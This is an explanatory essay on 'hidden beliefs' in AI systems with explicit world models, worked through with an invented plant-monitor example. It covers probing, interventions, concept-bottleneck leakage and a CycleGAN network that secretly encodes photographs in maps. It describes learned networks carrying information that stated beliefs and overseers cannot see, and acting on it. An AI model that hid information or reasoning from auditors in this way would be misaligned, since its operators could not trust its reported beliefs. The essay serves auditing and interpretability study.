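# Beliefs hidden in the learned networks of AI systems with explicit world models

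## Explicit world models and the learned networks around them

A world model is the component of an AI system that represents how the world works, which the system uses to predict or explain its observations. The term dates from the early years of AI and robotics, and it covers anything from a hand-written table of machine faults to a neural network that predicts the next second of video. *World Models and Predictive Coding for Cognitive and Developmental Robotics* (Taniguchi, Murata and colleagues, 2023) describes two processes in such a model: prediction, which goes from a state of the world to the observation it would produce, and inference, which goes from an observation back to the states that might have produced it. Planning also involves actions. *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), discusses a model that takes the present state and an imagined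 action and returns the next state.

Some designers name the model's variables and attach probabilities that people can read. Those probabilities are the system's stated belief (or explicit belief state). The appeal is that anyone can inspect the model to check whether the system reports honestly. But the system always needs other parts to turn camera images into values for the named variables, suggest which explanations to weigh, and choose what to look at next. Designers now mostly use neural networks for these jobs, and the variables inside those networks have no names.

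### One camera frame, from lens to report

The following example and its numbers are invented. An AI system monitors a chemical plant, and its explicit model includes three possible causes of a pressure alarm: a pump fault, a valve leak, or tampering with the pressure sensor. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that exactly one of them caused the alarm. The cause is a latent variable, meaning that nobody observes it directly and the system has to infer it. Three learned networks surround the model: one processes camera images, one suggests causes, and one sends inspectors.

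The model starts from a prior, the probabilities it assigns before it takes in the new evidence. Past alarms suggest 60% for a pump fault, 35% for a valve leak and 5% for tampering.

At 14:02 a camera delivers a frame of about two million pixels. The explicit model has no variables for pixels, so the frame goes first to the encoder, the perception network that turns raw input into the variables or codes the world model uses. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) describes the encoder's job as compression, keeping structure relevant to the task and dropping the rest. LeCun wants it to drop unpredictable detail in particular. Here the encoder reduces the frame to one declared field, "vapour near the valve: yes".

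The proposal network then takes this code and proposes which causes the system should evaluate. This step hardly matters with three causes, since the system can try them all, but it becomes very important when "pump fault" is divided into faults in four hundred specific bearings and seals.

An evaluator then assigns a probability or score to whatever the proposal network has suggested. In the plant monitor the evaluator is the explicit model itself, and it applies Bayes' rule:

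$$P(\text{cause}\mid\text{code})=\frac{P(\text{code}\mid\text{cause})\,P(\text{cause})}{\sum_{c}P(\text{code}\mid c)\,P(c)}$$

The result is the posterior, the probabilities after updating the prior on the evidence. Vapour is six times as likely with a valve leak as with either alternative, so the probability of a valve leak rises from 35% to 76%.

The query network now chooses the next observation. A common measure for this choice is the expected information gain, which is how far the answer would move the probabilities on average. Taniguchi and colleagues call it epistemic value. Inspecting the pump would mean stopping it, so that option is not considered here. Sending someone to the valve has an expected gain of about 0.46 bits. Looking inside the sensor cabinet has an expected gain of at most 0.13 bits, because the model already gives tampering a probability of only 2%. *Action and Perception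 as Divergence Minimization* (Hafner, Ortega and colleagues, 2020), a theoretical paper without experiments, derives perception and this kind of exploration from a single objective. Under that objective, an agent infers representations that are informative about its past inputs, then seeks future inputs that are informative about its representations.

So the inspector walks to the valve and finds no leak. Inspectors miss one leak in ten, and the valve keeps some probability.

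| Cause | Prior | Chance of vapour in the frame | After the frame | Chance of "no leak found" | After the inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump fault | 60% | 10% | 22% | 95% | 69% |
| Valve leak | 35% | 60% | 76% | 10% | 25% |
| Sensor tampering | 5% | 10% | 2% | 95% | 6% |

The monitor then sends the operator a message: probably the pump, about 70%.

A laptop can do this sum instantly, but in models of realistic size the denominator becomes a sum or integral over more combinations than any computer could enumerate. Ritchie, Horsfall and Goodman (2016), in *Deep Amortized Inference for Probabilistic Programs*, explain the difficulty for probabilistic programs, which are ordinary programs with added instructions for making random choices and for conditioning on data. Running such a program forward, from causes to data, is easy, but inferring the causes from the data is hard. The usual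 approximate methods start from scratch on each case, even if they have just solved a nearly identical one.

Amortized inference moves that computation to training time. A network is trained on many cases and then gives approximate posterior answers immediately. In the system of Ritchie and colleagues, the trained part is a "guide program", which makes the same random choices as the original program in the same order, but uses neural networks to compute the probabilities of each choice from the data. Training pushes the guide's samples towards the true posterior. Taniguchi and colleagues describe a similar change in robotics, where classical systems inverted the prediction model exactly by Bayes' theorem and newer ones often train an inference network.

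A well-trained guide is therefore itself an estimate of the posterior. If the plant monitor's proposal network was trained this way, the monitor contains two estimates of the alarm's cause, and the operator's screen shows only one of them.

### Four families of design

Systems with roughly this anatomy come from several research traditions.

- Probabilistic programs with neural proposals, like that of Ritchie and colleagues, let a network suggest values for the latent variables while the written program supplies the probabilities.
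- Planners with learned models imagine sequences of future states before acting, and programs in the line of AlphaGo and AlphaZero add a network that nominates moves and another component that evaluates them.
- LeCun's modular architecture trains an encoder together with a predictor that works on the encoder's abstract representations, and it finds actions by optimising towards a target state.
- Scientist AI, which Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose as a non-agentic predictor, pairs a network that suggests explanatory statements with one that estimates their probabilities.

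These systems differ in how much of the world model people can read. The author of a probabilistic program names its variables. Scientist AI goes further by using sentences in natural language or logic as the variables themselves. An earlier account of the design, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), already required both the system's theories and the queries put to it to be logical statements. A learned planner usually works with vectors of numbers whose coordinates have no declared meaning.

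In Oh's usage, a world model is explicit when it contains a separate dynamics function that a planner can run forward, and implicit when predictive knowledge is spread through a large network with no such function. By that definition, a planner with unnamed vectors has an explicit world model, but it may still have almost no stated beliefs, because a stated belief requires named variables with probabilities attached.

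### Why a stated belief makes honesty look checkable

An ordinary network trained from input to output produces an answer but nothing to check it against. If it outputs "valve leak", the operator can later find out whether that was true, but not easily whether the network contained a better answer at the time. Getting a trained system to report the knowledge it contains is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), where "latent" means unreported.

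Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes an ambitious goal for inspecting AI systems, which he calls thought logging. A thought log is a running record of a system's most relevant propositional attitudes, which are attitudes such as belief, desire or degree of confidence towards statements about the world. He regards this as a long-term project for today's networks. An explicit world model seems to supply much of the log without extra work. If the monitor's message reads "valve leak, almost certainly" but the model assigns a leak a probability of 25%, anyone can notice the discrepancy without understanding neural networks.

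The stated belief can also be compared with what happens. If the model is calibrated, about 70% of the alarms to which it assigned a 70% chance of a pump fault turn out to be pump faults. Bengio and colleagues define an honest predictor as one that is calibrated, fair and non-strategic. A predictor can be honest in this sense and still be wrong, for instance because it had too little data.

A third comparison needs no outside facts at all. Probabilities for related statements have to fit together, and the law of total probability gives one such constraint:

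$$P(X)=\sum_{z}P(z)\,P(X\mid z)$$

Suppose the operator asks whether the plant will have to shut down today. The model puts the chance of a shutdown at 20% given a pump fault, 80% given a leak and 10% given tampering. Weighted by the probabilities of those causes (69%, 25% and 6%), that comes to about 34%. If the monitor answers 10% when asked directly, its answers depend on how the operator phrases the question, and at least one of its numbers is wrong. *Latent Coherence* (2026) uses the same identity to test current language models, which have not been specially trained to satisfy it.

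These advantages are real, but each comparison checks a stated belief against a message, the historical record, or another stated belief. All of these checks can pass even when a network in the system holds much more than the stated beliefs.

An audit of a world model's track record can show whether its stated beliefs are calibrated, but not whether its encoder can tell apart cases that the model cannot. Suppose that 6% of the alarms with vapour in the frame and no leak on inspection involve tampering. A stated belief of 6% is then perfectly calibrated. Suppose also that the camera captures whether the door of the sensor cabinet is open, and that this fact would separate nearly all the tampered cases from the innocent ones. The 6% is still calibrated, because calibration only requires the stated probabilities to be right on average over the cases that the model cannot tell apart.

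### What a hidden belief is

A hidden belief is information about the world that a learned network holds and can use but that the stated belief does not express.

In a second version of the afternoon, the cabinet door stands open in a corner of the 14:02 frame. The declared code has a field for vapour but none for doors, so the explicit model still puts tampering at 2%. But the encoder learned from years of footage, and some of its inner activations (the numbers passing between its layers) rise whenever that door is open. An engineer had connected the query network to the encoder's inner layer as well as to the stated belief, because it performed better with richer input. The query network therefore receives these activations too, and it sends the inspector to the cabinet.

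Under the stated belief, this makes no sense, since a visit to the cabinet is worth at most 0.13 bits and a visit to the valve 0.46. It does make sense if the system as a whole treats tampering as likely. The hidden belief does some good in this example, but the query network could instead have learned to keep inspectors away from the cabinet, and the operator's screen would still show 2%.

Chalmers offers a way to talk about "beliefs" in AI systems without settling whether machines have minds. He counts models, goals and probabilities in these systems as generalised propositional attitudes, and includes even a thermostat, which plausibly represents the current temperature and has a goal for it. He also separates occurrent attitudes, which are active at a given time and encoded in a neural network's activations, from dispositional ones, which are stored in the weights until something activates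 them. The plant monitor can have both. The activations that track the door at 14:02 are occurrent, while the learned tendency to treat open doors as a sign of tampering is dispositional. An auditor who examines the system on a day when every door is closed will find no activity that reveals this tendency.

Philosophers discussed a similar problem long before deep learning. In *Brainstorms* (1978), Daniel Dennett reported a chess-program designer's criticism of a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could count on chasing that queen around the board. Yet the program's many explicit representations included nothing to the effect that the queen should come out early.

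Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, described several different ways in which the passage could be true. The information might lie in the order of operations. If a fault-finding program tests the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply, then when it reaches the capacitors it carries the information that the power supply is fine, though no entry in memory records this. Or the information might depend on the surroundings. Driving directions made up of lefts, rights and counted houses lead to a particular address without containing it, and a chess program with poor tactics for the centre might have its queen drawn out, game after game, by opponents who exploit this weakness. Or the program might execute a rule for early queen moves, much as a rubber band "executes" the rule that it stretches when pulled.

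Cummins denied that executing such a rule amounts to believing anything. He held that a belief requires at least a representation that can serve as a premise in the system's reasoning and that evidence can count for or against. Some hidden beliefs would fail this standard. For example, a query network might send people to open cabinets by reflex, with no inner state that stands for tampering. The broader usage is still defensible, because the operator wants to know whether the system acts on the 2% on her screen, and a reflex can make it act otherwise just as a representation can. The distinction does matter when searching for hidden beliefs, because an auditor can look for a representation inside a network, whereas information of the driving-directions kind is partly in the plant, and examining the network alone may never reveal it.

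Hidden beliefs also differ from what logicians call implicit beliefs. In *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, Levesque (1984) was dissatisfied with the standard formal treatment, in which anyone who believes some statements automatically believes everything that follows from them. He distinguished explicit beliefs, which an agent actively holds to be true, from implicit beliefs, which follow logically from the explicit ones. In the plant monitor, "pump fault 69%" and "valve leak 25%" are explicit. The 31% probability that the cause is something other than the pump is implicit, because anyone with the model can calculate it even if it was never written down. The open cabinet door is not implicit in this sense, because it can't be derived from the stated belief.

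A large world model may have consequences that would take a century to compute, and a network may have learned some of them from experience. Such knowledge is in principle implicit in Levesque's sense, but it is effectively hidden from an auditor with a week and an ordinary budget. This suggests that a workable definition of hidden beliefs has to take computing power into account.

### Usable information

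Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of what one variable reveals about another, is how much learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is too broad a test for hidden beliefs. The test would be whether the encoder's activations carry information about tampering beyond the stated belief, but the raw video carries that information too. If the cabinet door is in the picture, the video file on the hard disk would also count as having a hidden belief about tampering.

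A theorem called the data processing inequality states that no computation on a signal can increase its mutual information with anything else. So by Shannon's measure, no amount of training can make an encoder's output more informative about the world than the pixels it receives. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) traces this problem to the unrealistic assumption that whoever receives the signal has unlimited computing power. Its leading example is a set of intercepted, encrypted messages, which have high mutual information with the enemy's plans but are useless to anyone who cannot break the cipher.

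Their repair is to fix in advance a set of prediction rules, $\mathcal V$, that the observer is able to use. The remaining uncertainty about $Y$ (say, whether there was tampering) given $X$ (say, the activations) is then the lowest average error, measured as negative log-probability, that any rule $f$ in the set can reach:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\ \mathbb E\big[-\log f[x](y)\big]$$

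The usable information is how much this falls when the observer goes from no input to seeing $X$:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$$

A technical condition lets the observer ignore $X$ if it does not help, so the quantity is never negative. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible rule, the definition reduces to Shannon's mutual information. With a limited $\mathcal V$, unlike mutual information, usable information can be created by computation. Decrypting a message creates it, and so does an encoder that turns two million pixels into a few numbers from which a simple rule can determine the state of a door. This matches the intuition that the encoder extracts something that was only implicit in the video file.

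Xu and colleagues also prove that one can estimate usable information from a finite sample, with an error that shrinks as the sample grows and is smaller for simpler sets of rules. Shannon information is hard to estimate for high-dimensional data such as activations, so usable information is considerably more practical for an auditor who has little more than an archive of past alarms.

However, the answer depends on the choice of $\mathcal V$. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls the measure observer-relative, and *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a representation can contain a lot of information about a fact but little usable information, because the fact is encoded in a highly nonlinear form. An auditor who uses only simple rules will then miss the fact, while a query network that can compute more complicated ones goes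 on using it. For a hidden belief, the relevant observer is the rest of the system, so $\mathcal V$ would ideally contain exactly the functions that the downstream networks can compute. In practice, auditors start with linear rules, and a negative result from those deserves only modest confidence.

### Three tests for a hidden belief

**A simple probe can read the hidden belief.** A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some fact from a network's activations. Comparing a probe on the activations with a probe on the stated belief can mislead, because an encoder might hold only the part of the truth that the stated belief lacks. Its probe could then score worse overall than the probe on the stated belief, and the investigator would wrongly conclude that the encoder held no hidden belief.

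Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, met this problem in language models and proposed a neat solution. They train one probe on the baseline alone, and a second on the baseline and the representation together. The gain from the first to the second estimates the usable information that the representation $\phi$ adds beyond the baseline $B$:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(\phi\to Y\mid B)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid B)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid B,\phi)$$

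In the experiments, $B$ was each word's embedding before the network took context into account, and $Y$ was a linguistic property such as part of speech. For the language model ELMo, the older method of subtracting one probe's score from the other's gave an estimated drop in part-of-speech information from 0.20 bits in the first contextual layer to 0.16 in the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the apparent loss was information that the word embedding already supplied.

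The stated belief is the natural baseline for measuring a hidden belief. Suppose an auditor collects past alarms, half with tampering and half without. A probe given only the stated belief leaves 0.85 bits of uncertainty about tampering, and a probe also given the encoder's inner layer leaves 0.30 bits. The encoder therefore holds 0.55 bits of usable information about tampering that the stated belief does not express.

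**Intervening on it changes behaviour.** A successful probe shows that the information is available, but not that anything uses it. For example, the encoder may well track the time of day from the shadows without this affecting where inspectors go. To test whether the information is used, the auditor sets the direction the probe found in the activations to its usual value for a closed door, changes nothing else, and runs the system again. If the inspector now goes to the valve, the query network was relying on the information about the door.

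A large enough push to a network's activations will disturb its output whatever they represent, so the auditor needs a control, such as an equally large push in a random direction. The test can also miss a fact the network uses, because the output may not change if the network stores that fact in two places and the auditor edits only one.

**Attributing the belief predicts behaviour.** The chess designer's remark passes this test. If "the monitor believes someone has tampered with the sensor" predicts the monitor's behaviour better than the 2% on the screen does, that is evidence for the attribution. The attribution should also predict behaviour other than what prompted it. A system that took tampering to be likely would presumably do more than send someone to the cabinet. Its proposal network might suggest fewer causes that assume the pressure reading is genuine, or its query network might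 ask for a reading from a second gauge. If nothing like this happens, "it sends people to open cabinets" predicts the behaviour just as well and is a weaker claim.

An old disagreement about interpreting people bears on how much an auditor can learn from behaviour alone. Chalmers recalls that Donald Davidson, in the 1970s, wanted to work out a person's beliefs from behaviour, whereas David Lewis let the interpreter use all the physical facts about the person. The third test uses only behaviour, as Davidson proposed. Probes and interventions fit Lewis's version, and they are possible because an AI developer has every physical fact about the network that could be relevant, which nobody has ever had about a human being.

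The tests can give different results. Dennett's chess program passes the third but would fail the first if Cummins's explanation based on exploitable tactics is right, because a probe would find nothing in it about early queen moves. The encoder's representation of the time of day passes the first and fails the second. A finding that passes all three is strong evidence that the system acts on something its stated belief leaves out.

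Even then, the auditor may have misidentified what the network represents. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) sets out four requirements for treating an internal state of a language model as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The intervention test covers use. According to the paper, neither accuracy nor coherence is sufficient on its own, and many internal structures are likely to be roughly coherent in the way that current probes look for. Uniformity, which comes in degrees, means that the system represents its beliefs in the same way across different subjects. If the direction that the auditor found also separates tampered from untampered sensors in a hall without cabinets, where the sign of tampering is a cut seal, then "tampering" is a fair label. If it responds only to one door under one camera, "door open" would be more accurate.

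Probes have another weakness that better statistics will not fix. To train one, the auditor needs past alarms labelled with their causes, and those labels are only what investigators concluded at the time. If someone tampered with a sensor skilfully enough to fool the investigators, they will have recorded the cause as "pump fault", and the probe will learn their mistake.

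## What the perception network knows and what it passes on

In the plant monitor, the encoder processes each camera frame in stages. Early layers respond to edges and textures, later ones to larger patterns such as pipes, plumes and doors, and the last hidden layer sums up the frame in perhaps a thousand activations. A small final layer turns these into the code, which has one number for each field the designers declared. For a yes-or-no field such as "vapour near the valve", the number lies between 0 and 1, and engineers usually treat it as a probability.

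Most of the information the encoder computes therefore goes no further than its last hidden layer. The few numbers it passes to the explicit model can still cause errors there, because they have assumptions about the world built into them and can carry far more information than their labels describe.

### Base rates inside a classifier

Suppose the designers add a field for tampering, and the encoder fills it in using a classifier, a network that sorts images into categories. At another plant, where only 1% of alarms involve tampering, the classifier outputs 0.9 for a frame. The probability of tampering could be 8%, 45% or 90%, depending on how common tampering was in the classifier's training data.

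A classifier learns how common each category is in its training data, and its output is a posterior based on those frequencies. Because tampering is rare, whoever collected the images probably added extra examples of it. If half of the training images showed tampering, an output of 0.9 means that the frame is nine times as likely with tampering as without. The real odds of tampering before seeing the frame are 1 to 99, so they rise to 9 to 99, or about 8%. If only 10% of the training images showed tampering, the starting odds in training were 1 to 9. An output of 0.9 then means that the frame is 81 times as likely with tampering as without, and the correct probability is about 45%.

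The general correction is to divide out the training prior and multiply by the true one:

$$P(c\mid x)\;\propto\;\frac{P_{\text{train}}(c\mid x)}{P_{\text{train}}(c)}\;P(c)$$

The results then need rescaling to add up to one. An explicit model already multiplies by its own prior, so it only needs the fraction. It is easy to give it the raw output by mistake, using 0.9 as the chance of this frame given tampering and 0.1 as the chance without tampering. The model then puts the probability of tampering at 8%, whatever the training data contained.

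| Share of tampering in the training images | How many times likelier the frame is with tampering | Correct probability | If the model reads 0.9 as a likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 | 8% | 8% |
| 10% | 81 | 45% | 8% |
| 1% | 891 | 90% | 8% |

In the bottom row, the training data matches the plant perfectly, and the mistake is worst because the model counts the rarity of tampering twice.

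The error compounds across video frames. Suppose 10% of the training images showed tampering and fog now covers the lens. The image gives the classifier no useful information, so it outputs its base rate of 0.1. A foggy frame is no evidence either way, but a model that treats 0.1 and 0.9 as likelihoods divides the odds of tampering by nine. Three foggy frames take the probability from 1% to about 1 in 72,000. A saboteur could therefore lower the monitor's estimate of the probability of tampering by smearing the lens.

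Speech recognition engineers dealt with this problem long ago. A hybrid recogniser combines a neural network with a hidden Markov model, an explicit probabilistic model of how speech moves from one sound to the next. The Markov model requires the probability of a slice of audio given a sound, but the network outputs the probability of a sound given the audio. *Information Theoretic Analysis of DNN-HMM Acoustic Modeling* (2017) describes the usual conversion, which divides the network's output by how often that sound occurs in the training data. The result is called a "scaled" likelihood because it lacks a factor for how probable the audio is overall. That factor is the same for every sound, so it does not affect comparisons between sounds, and *Novel Hybrid DNN Approaches for Speaker Verification* (2021) sets it to a constant.

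In practice the division may not be enough. *HMM vs. CTC for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2022) describes training a hybrid recogniser from scratch with the network's output, the prior and the transition probabilities each raised to a tuned power. It reports that good tuning was essential for the best performance. One likely reason is that neighbouring slices of audio are similar, so multiplying their likelihoods counts the same evidence several times. Neighbouring video frames have the same problem.

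The correction also assumes that tampering looks the same in the plant as in the training images. If staff staged the extra examples in a clean test hall, division will not fix the mismatch. The network can also learn separate base rates for different conditions. If the training data contained more tampering at night, the classifier will output higher numbers for dark frames. This is a hidden belief about when people tamper with sensors, and dividing by a single average does not remove it. An explicit model with its own variable for the night shift would then count the effect twice.

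### How much a code can hold

Suppose the code has ten yes-or-no fields and the encoder passes on a probability for each. The ten probabilities take up 320 bits when stored as standard 32-bit numbers, though slightly fewer are usable because the values have to lie between 0 and 1. If the probabilities are rounded to two decimals, each has 101 possible values, and together they hold about 67 bits. Ten plain yes-or-no answers hold 10 bits.

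The spare capacity makes leakage possible, where a code carries information beyond its declared meaning. For example, the encoder might put the chance of vapour at 0.83 when the cabinet door is closed and at 0.84 when it is open. An operator would see nothing odd in either number. The difference would barely affect an explicit model with a handwritten table of likelihoods, but a neural network trained on these codes could learn to tell from the second decimal whether the door is open.

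Researchers have studied leakage most closely in concept bottleneck models. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) defines them as two networks. The first predicts human-chosen concepts from an image, such as whether a knee X-ray shows bone spurs, and the second predicts the final answer, such as the severity of the arthritis, from those concepts alone. In independent training, the second network learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, it learns from the first network's outputs after the first network has been trained. In joint training, both networks learn at once, and a weight, $\lambda$, sets how much correct concepts count relative to correct answers.

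Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested the bottleneck by narrowing it to a single concept. They used 36,369 knee X-rays with ten clinical concepts, and trained models to predict the severity grade through one concept at a time. An "oracle" predicted the grade from the true value of the same concept. If the bottleneck works, a model shouldn't do much better than the oracle. But the oracle's typical error ranged from 0.59 to 0.80 grades across the ten concepts, while the jointly trained models' error ranged from 0.44 to 0.50. Using all ten concepts only reduced the joint model's error to 0.42, so the single number labelled as one clinical sign apparently contained almost all the information about severity that the model could get from the X-ray.

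Joint training encourages the first network to pass extra information to the second, because this can help the second network. Margeloiu and colleagues argued that sequential training creates no such incentive, and found that sequential models performed about as well as the oracle. But the sequential models had a lower error than the oracle on nine of the ten concepts, by up to 0.09.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that leakage can occur even when the first network's training does not reward it. The task was to predict whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed all fours and fives from the data, so the true label for both concepts was always "no" and gave no information about the digit. They trained the first network without reference to the task, froze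 it, and trained the second on its output probabilities. The second network classified 69% of digits correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

This happens because a classifier's output depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between the categories. Two digits that are clearly not fours still get slightly different scores because one is more like a four. The scores for "is a 4" roughly preserved the order of the images along their main direction of variation, and position along that direction alone predicts whether a digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy.

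Even meaningless concepts can pass on useful information. Mahinpei and colleagues next drew random planes through the space of possible images and used the side of each plane an image fell on as a concept. With 100 such concepts, the second network predicted odd or even with 92% accuracy from probabilities and 78% from yes-or-no values. A similar network that received all the pixels reached 99%.

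A missing variable makes leakage worse. In another of their experiments, the answer depended on three independent facts, but the code had variables for only two. Predicting the answer from the true values of those two facts gave an AUC of 0.875, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A jointly trained model with only those two variables scored 0.999, and each variable also predicted the third fact with an AUC of about 0.75. Adding a spare unnamed variable did not reliably move the third fact into it. Training the variables to be uncorrelated also failed, since uncorrelated variables can still depend on each other. So a plant monitor with fields for the pump and the valve but not the door could easily end up with information about the door in both fields.

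Leakage does harm when a person corrects the code. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained models to identify 200 species of bird from 112 concepts such as wing colour. One jointly trained model with a low weight on concepts named the right species 82.1% of the time, although it got the full set of concepts right for only 0.1% of the pictures. Replacing its predicted concepts with the true ones made the model do worse, because the true values overwrote the information it had been using. An operator who corrects a field in the plant monitor could make its conclusions worse in the same way.

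### Measuring leakage

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) explains leakage with two terms from information theory. A representation is sufficient for a variable if it keeps all the information about that variable, and minimal if it keeps no other information. Training an encoder to predict a named variable rewards sufficiency but not minimality.

Accuracy alone won't reveal the problem. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model meant to tell from a picture whether someone is male, which encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". To compute its leakage score, the paper ranks the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the answer. Starting with the least correlated, it measures how much better the learned values predict the answer than the true ones. The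 score is zero if the learned values never do better.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) applies two published measures to four designs. Concept-task leakage is the extra information a predicted concept carries about the answer, beyond what the concept's true value carries. Inter-concept leakage is the extra information two predicted concepts carry about each other, beyond what their true values carry. An ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 0.052 and 0.012, respectively. A design that represents each concept by a vector scored about twice as high on both measures, and one with probabilistic concepts scored higher still, at 0.108 and 0.041. The figures come from one training run per design, so the ranking is tentative.

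The fourth design, ECBM, had almost no leakage, with scores of 0.002 and 0.000. According to the paper, this is because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts. The answer did not depend on information carried in the code, so an auditor should read a low leakage score together with a diagram of how the model's parts connect.

### A map that contains a photograph

Leakage can also occur in something a person looks at directly. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained an image-translation system called CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network turns photographs into maps, and another turns maps into photographs. Training rewarded the networks for producing realistic maps and for recovering the original photograph from the generated map.

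The returned photographs were nearly identical to the originals, although a perfect round trip should be impossible because one map fits many photographs that differ in roof colours or the positions of trees. In one case, a pattern of black dots on a white roof came back exactly, even though the map showed that area as solid grey.

The first network had hidden the photograph in the map as a faint, fine-grained pattern, which Chu and colleagues made visible by boosting the contrast. Adding fine-grained noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256 to the map was enough to do nearly the maximum damage to the returned photograph, and ordinary JPEG compression destroyed it. Smoother noise, spread over several pixels, had little effect.

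Nobody designed this code. The two networks learned it during training because the system's objective required them to transmit information that a realistic map doesn't include. The second network also adapted as training went on, so that smaller and smaller changes to a map were enough to make it produce a chosen photograph.

Many world models learn under similar pressure. Hafner and colleagues show that fitting an expressive world model pushes its internal variables to carry as much information about the input as possible. If a designer trains an encoder with named fields so that another network can redraw the frame from them, the encoder will tend to store information about the door in the vapour reading. LeCun's approach, which predicts abstract representations instead of redrawing pixels, should relieve some of this pressure, although any downstream objective that benefits from information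 about the door would restore it.

Chu and colleagues suggested adding a fourth channel to the map image to hold the information openly, but left this for future work.

### What discrete codes and side variables cost

The obvious remedy for leakage is to train the two networks independently and pass on only yes-or-no values, called a "hard" code. Havasi and colleagues compared this with "soft" codes, which pass on probabilities, on the bird task and a hospital task. The hospital task was to predict a patient's early warning score (0 to 15) from 22 concepts such as "severe fever".

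| Code | All bird concepts right | Right species | Right warning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint training ($\lambda=0.1$) | 47.9% | 82.7% | 48.0% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% | 46.6% |
| Hard, each concept predicted in turn | 81.4% | 81.7% | 48.5% |

Going from soft to hard lowered performance by 3.2 percentage points on birds and 1.4 on the warning score. Most of this loss occurred because the ordinary hard model predicts every concept separately, so it can assign a substantial probability to a bird with both a solid and a striped wing. Predicting the concepts one after another, with each prediction taking account of the earlier ones, removed the loss on the hospital task and all but one percentage point of it on birds. However, one pass through the hospital data then took 173 seconds instead of 27.

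In both of these tasks the named concepts contained everything relevant. To test what happens otherwise, Havasi and colleagues withheld some of the concepts and added a side channel of unnamed yes-or-no variables, 20 for the hospital task and 100 for the bird task. The side channel brought the hard models back up to the accuracy of the leaky ones. A small extra network can also predict the unnamed variables from the named ones, so an operator can see what the system would conclude from the named variables alone.

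Havasi and colleagues found that corrections to a model with a side channel stayed nearly as effective as in a model trained on the full set of concepts, yet *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) cites them for the claim that a side channel sacrifices the ability to correct the model. The paper's objection about interpretability is stronger, because an operator who sees 100 unnamed bits knows that the system is using extra information but not what it is. That is still better than having the same information hidden in the decimals of "wing colour", because she can switch the side channel off and see what changes.

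Hard codes have another drawback in a system that reasons by Bayes' rule. The plant's explicit model treats every "vapour: yes" as six times as likely with a valve leak as without one, whether the frame shows a faint haze or a thick cloud. The correction for base rates depends on a graded output, which a yes-or-no code doesn't provide. A few coarse levels of evidence may be a sensible compromise. With eight levels per field, ten fields hold 30 bits.

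Even a coarse code may carry a hidden signal. JPEG compression broke the hidden signal in CycleGAN's maps, but those networks had never trained with compression. Two networks trained together with rounding could probably learn a coarser signal that survives it. The 10-bit limit also applies to each frame separately, so at one frame per second, ten yes-or-no fields can carry 36,000 bits in an hour. That limit doesn't cover information that reaches the rest of the system by other routes.

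### Knowledge with no variable to go to

With a perfectly clean code, information about the open cabinet door reaches the encoder's last hidden layer but goes no further, because the explicit model has no variable for it. If no other network reads the encoder's inner layers, the rest of the system cannot act on that information, and the only harm is that the stated belief is worse than it could have been. If the query network does read them, the system has the hidden belief that sent the inspector to the cabinet.

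Havasi and colleagues proposed a completeness score that measures how much the named variables leave out:

$$C=\frac{I(y;c)}{I(y;c,x)}$$

Here $y$ is the answer, $c$ the named variables, $x$ the raw input, and $I$ mutual information. A score of 1 means the input adds nothing once the named variables are known. In the auditor's test on past alarms, the stated belief reduced uncertainty about tampering from 1 bit to 0.85, and adding the encoder's inner layer reduced it to 0.30. If we replace mutual information with usable information and the raw frame with the inner layer, the score is 0.15 divided by 0.70, or about 0.21, so the stated belief contains roughly a fifth of what the system could find out about tampering.

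The remedy is to add a variable for the door and the probability that it stands open under each cause. The designers can tell from a low completeness score that something is missing, but they still have to work out what it is. They also have to check that the new variable tracks the door, which is harder than naming it. Margeloiu and colleagues looked at which parts of a picture affected the concept "wing pattern" and found that the whole bird did, though they cautioned that their visualisation methods might be at fault.

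### What a recurrent state can remember

The encoder so far has handled one frame at a time. Many agents also have a recurrent state, a vector of numbers that the network updates at every step and that serves as its memory. The best-known examples are the Dreamer agents, which learn a world model from images and rewards. *Do Agents Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2024) sets out the parts. At each step, a recurrent network computes a new memory from the previous memory, code and action, and an encoder then computes the current code from that memory and the new image:

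$$h_t=f(h_{t-1},z_{t-1},a_{t-1}),\qquad z_t\sim q(z_t\mid h_t,o_t)$$

Here $h$ is the memory, $z$ the code, $a$ the action and $o$ the image. Other networks use $h$ and $z$ together to predict the reward, the image, and whether the episode will continue.

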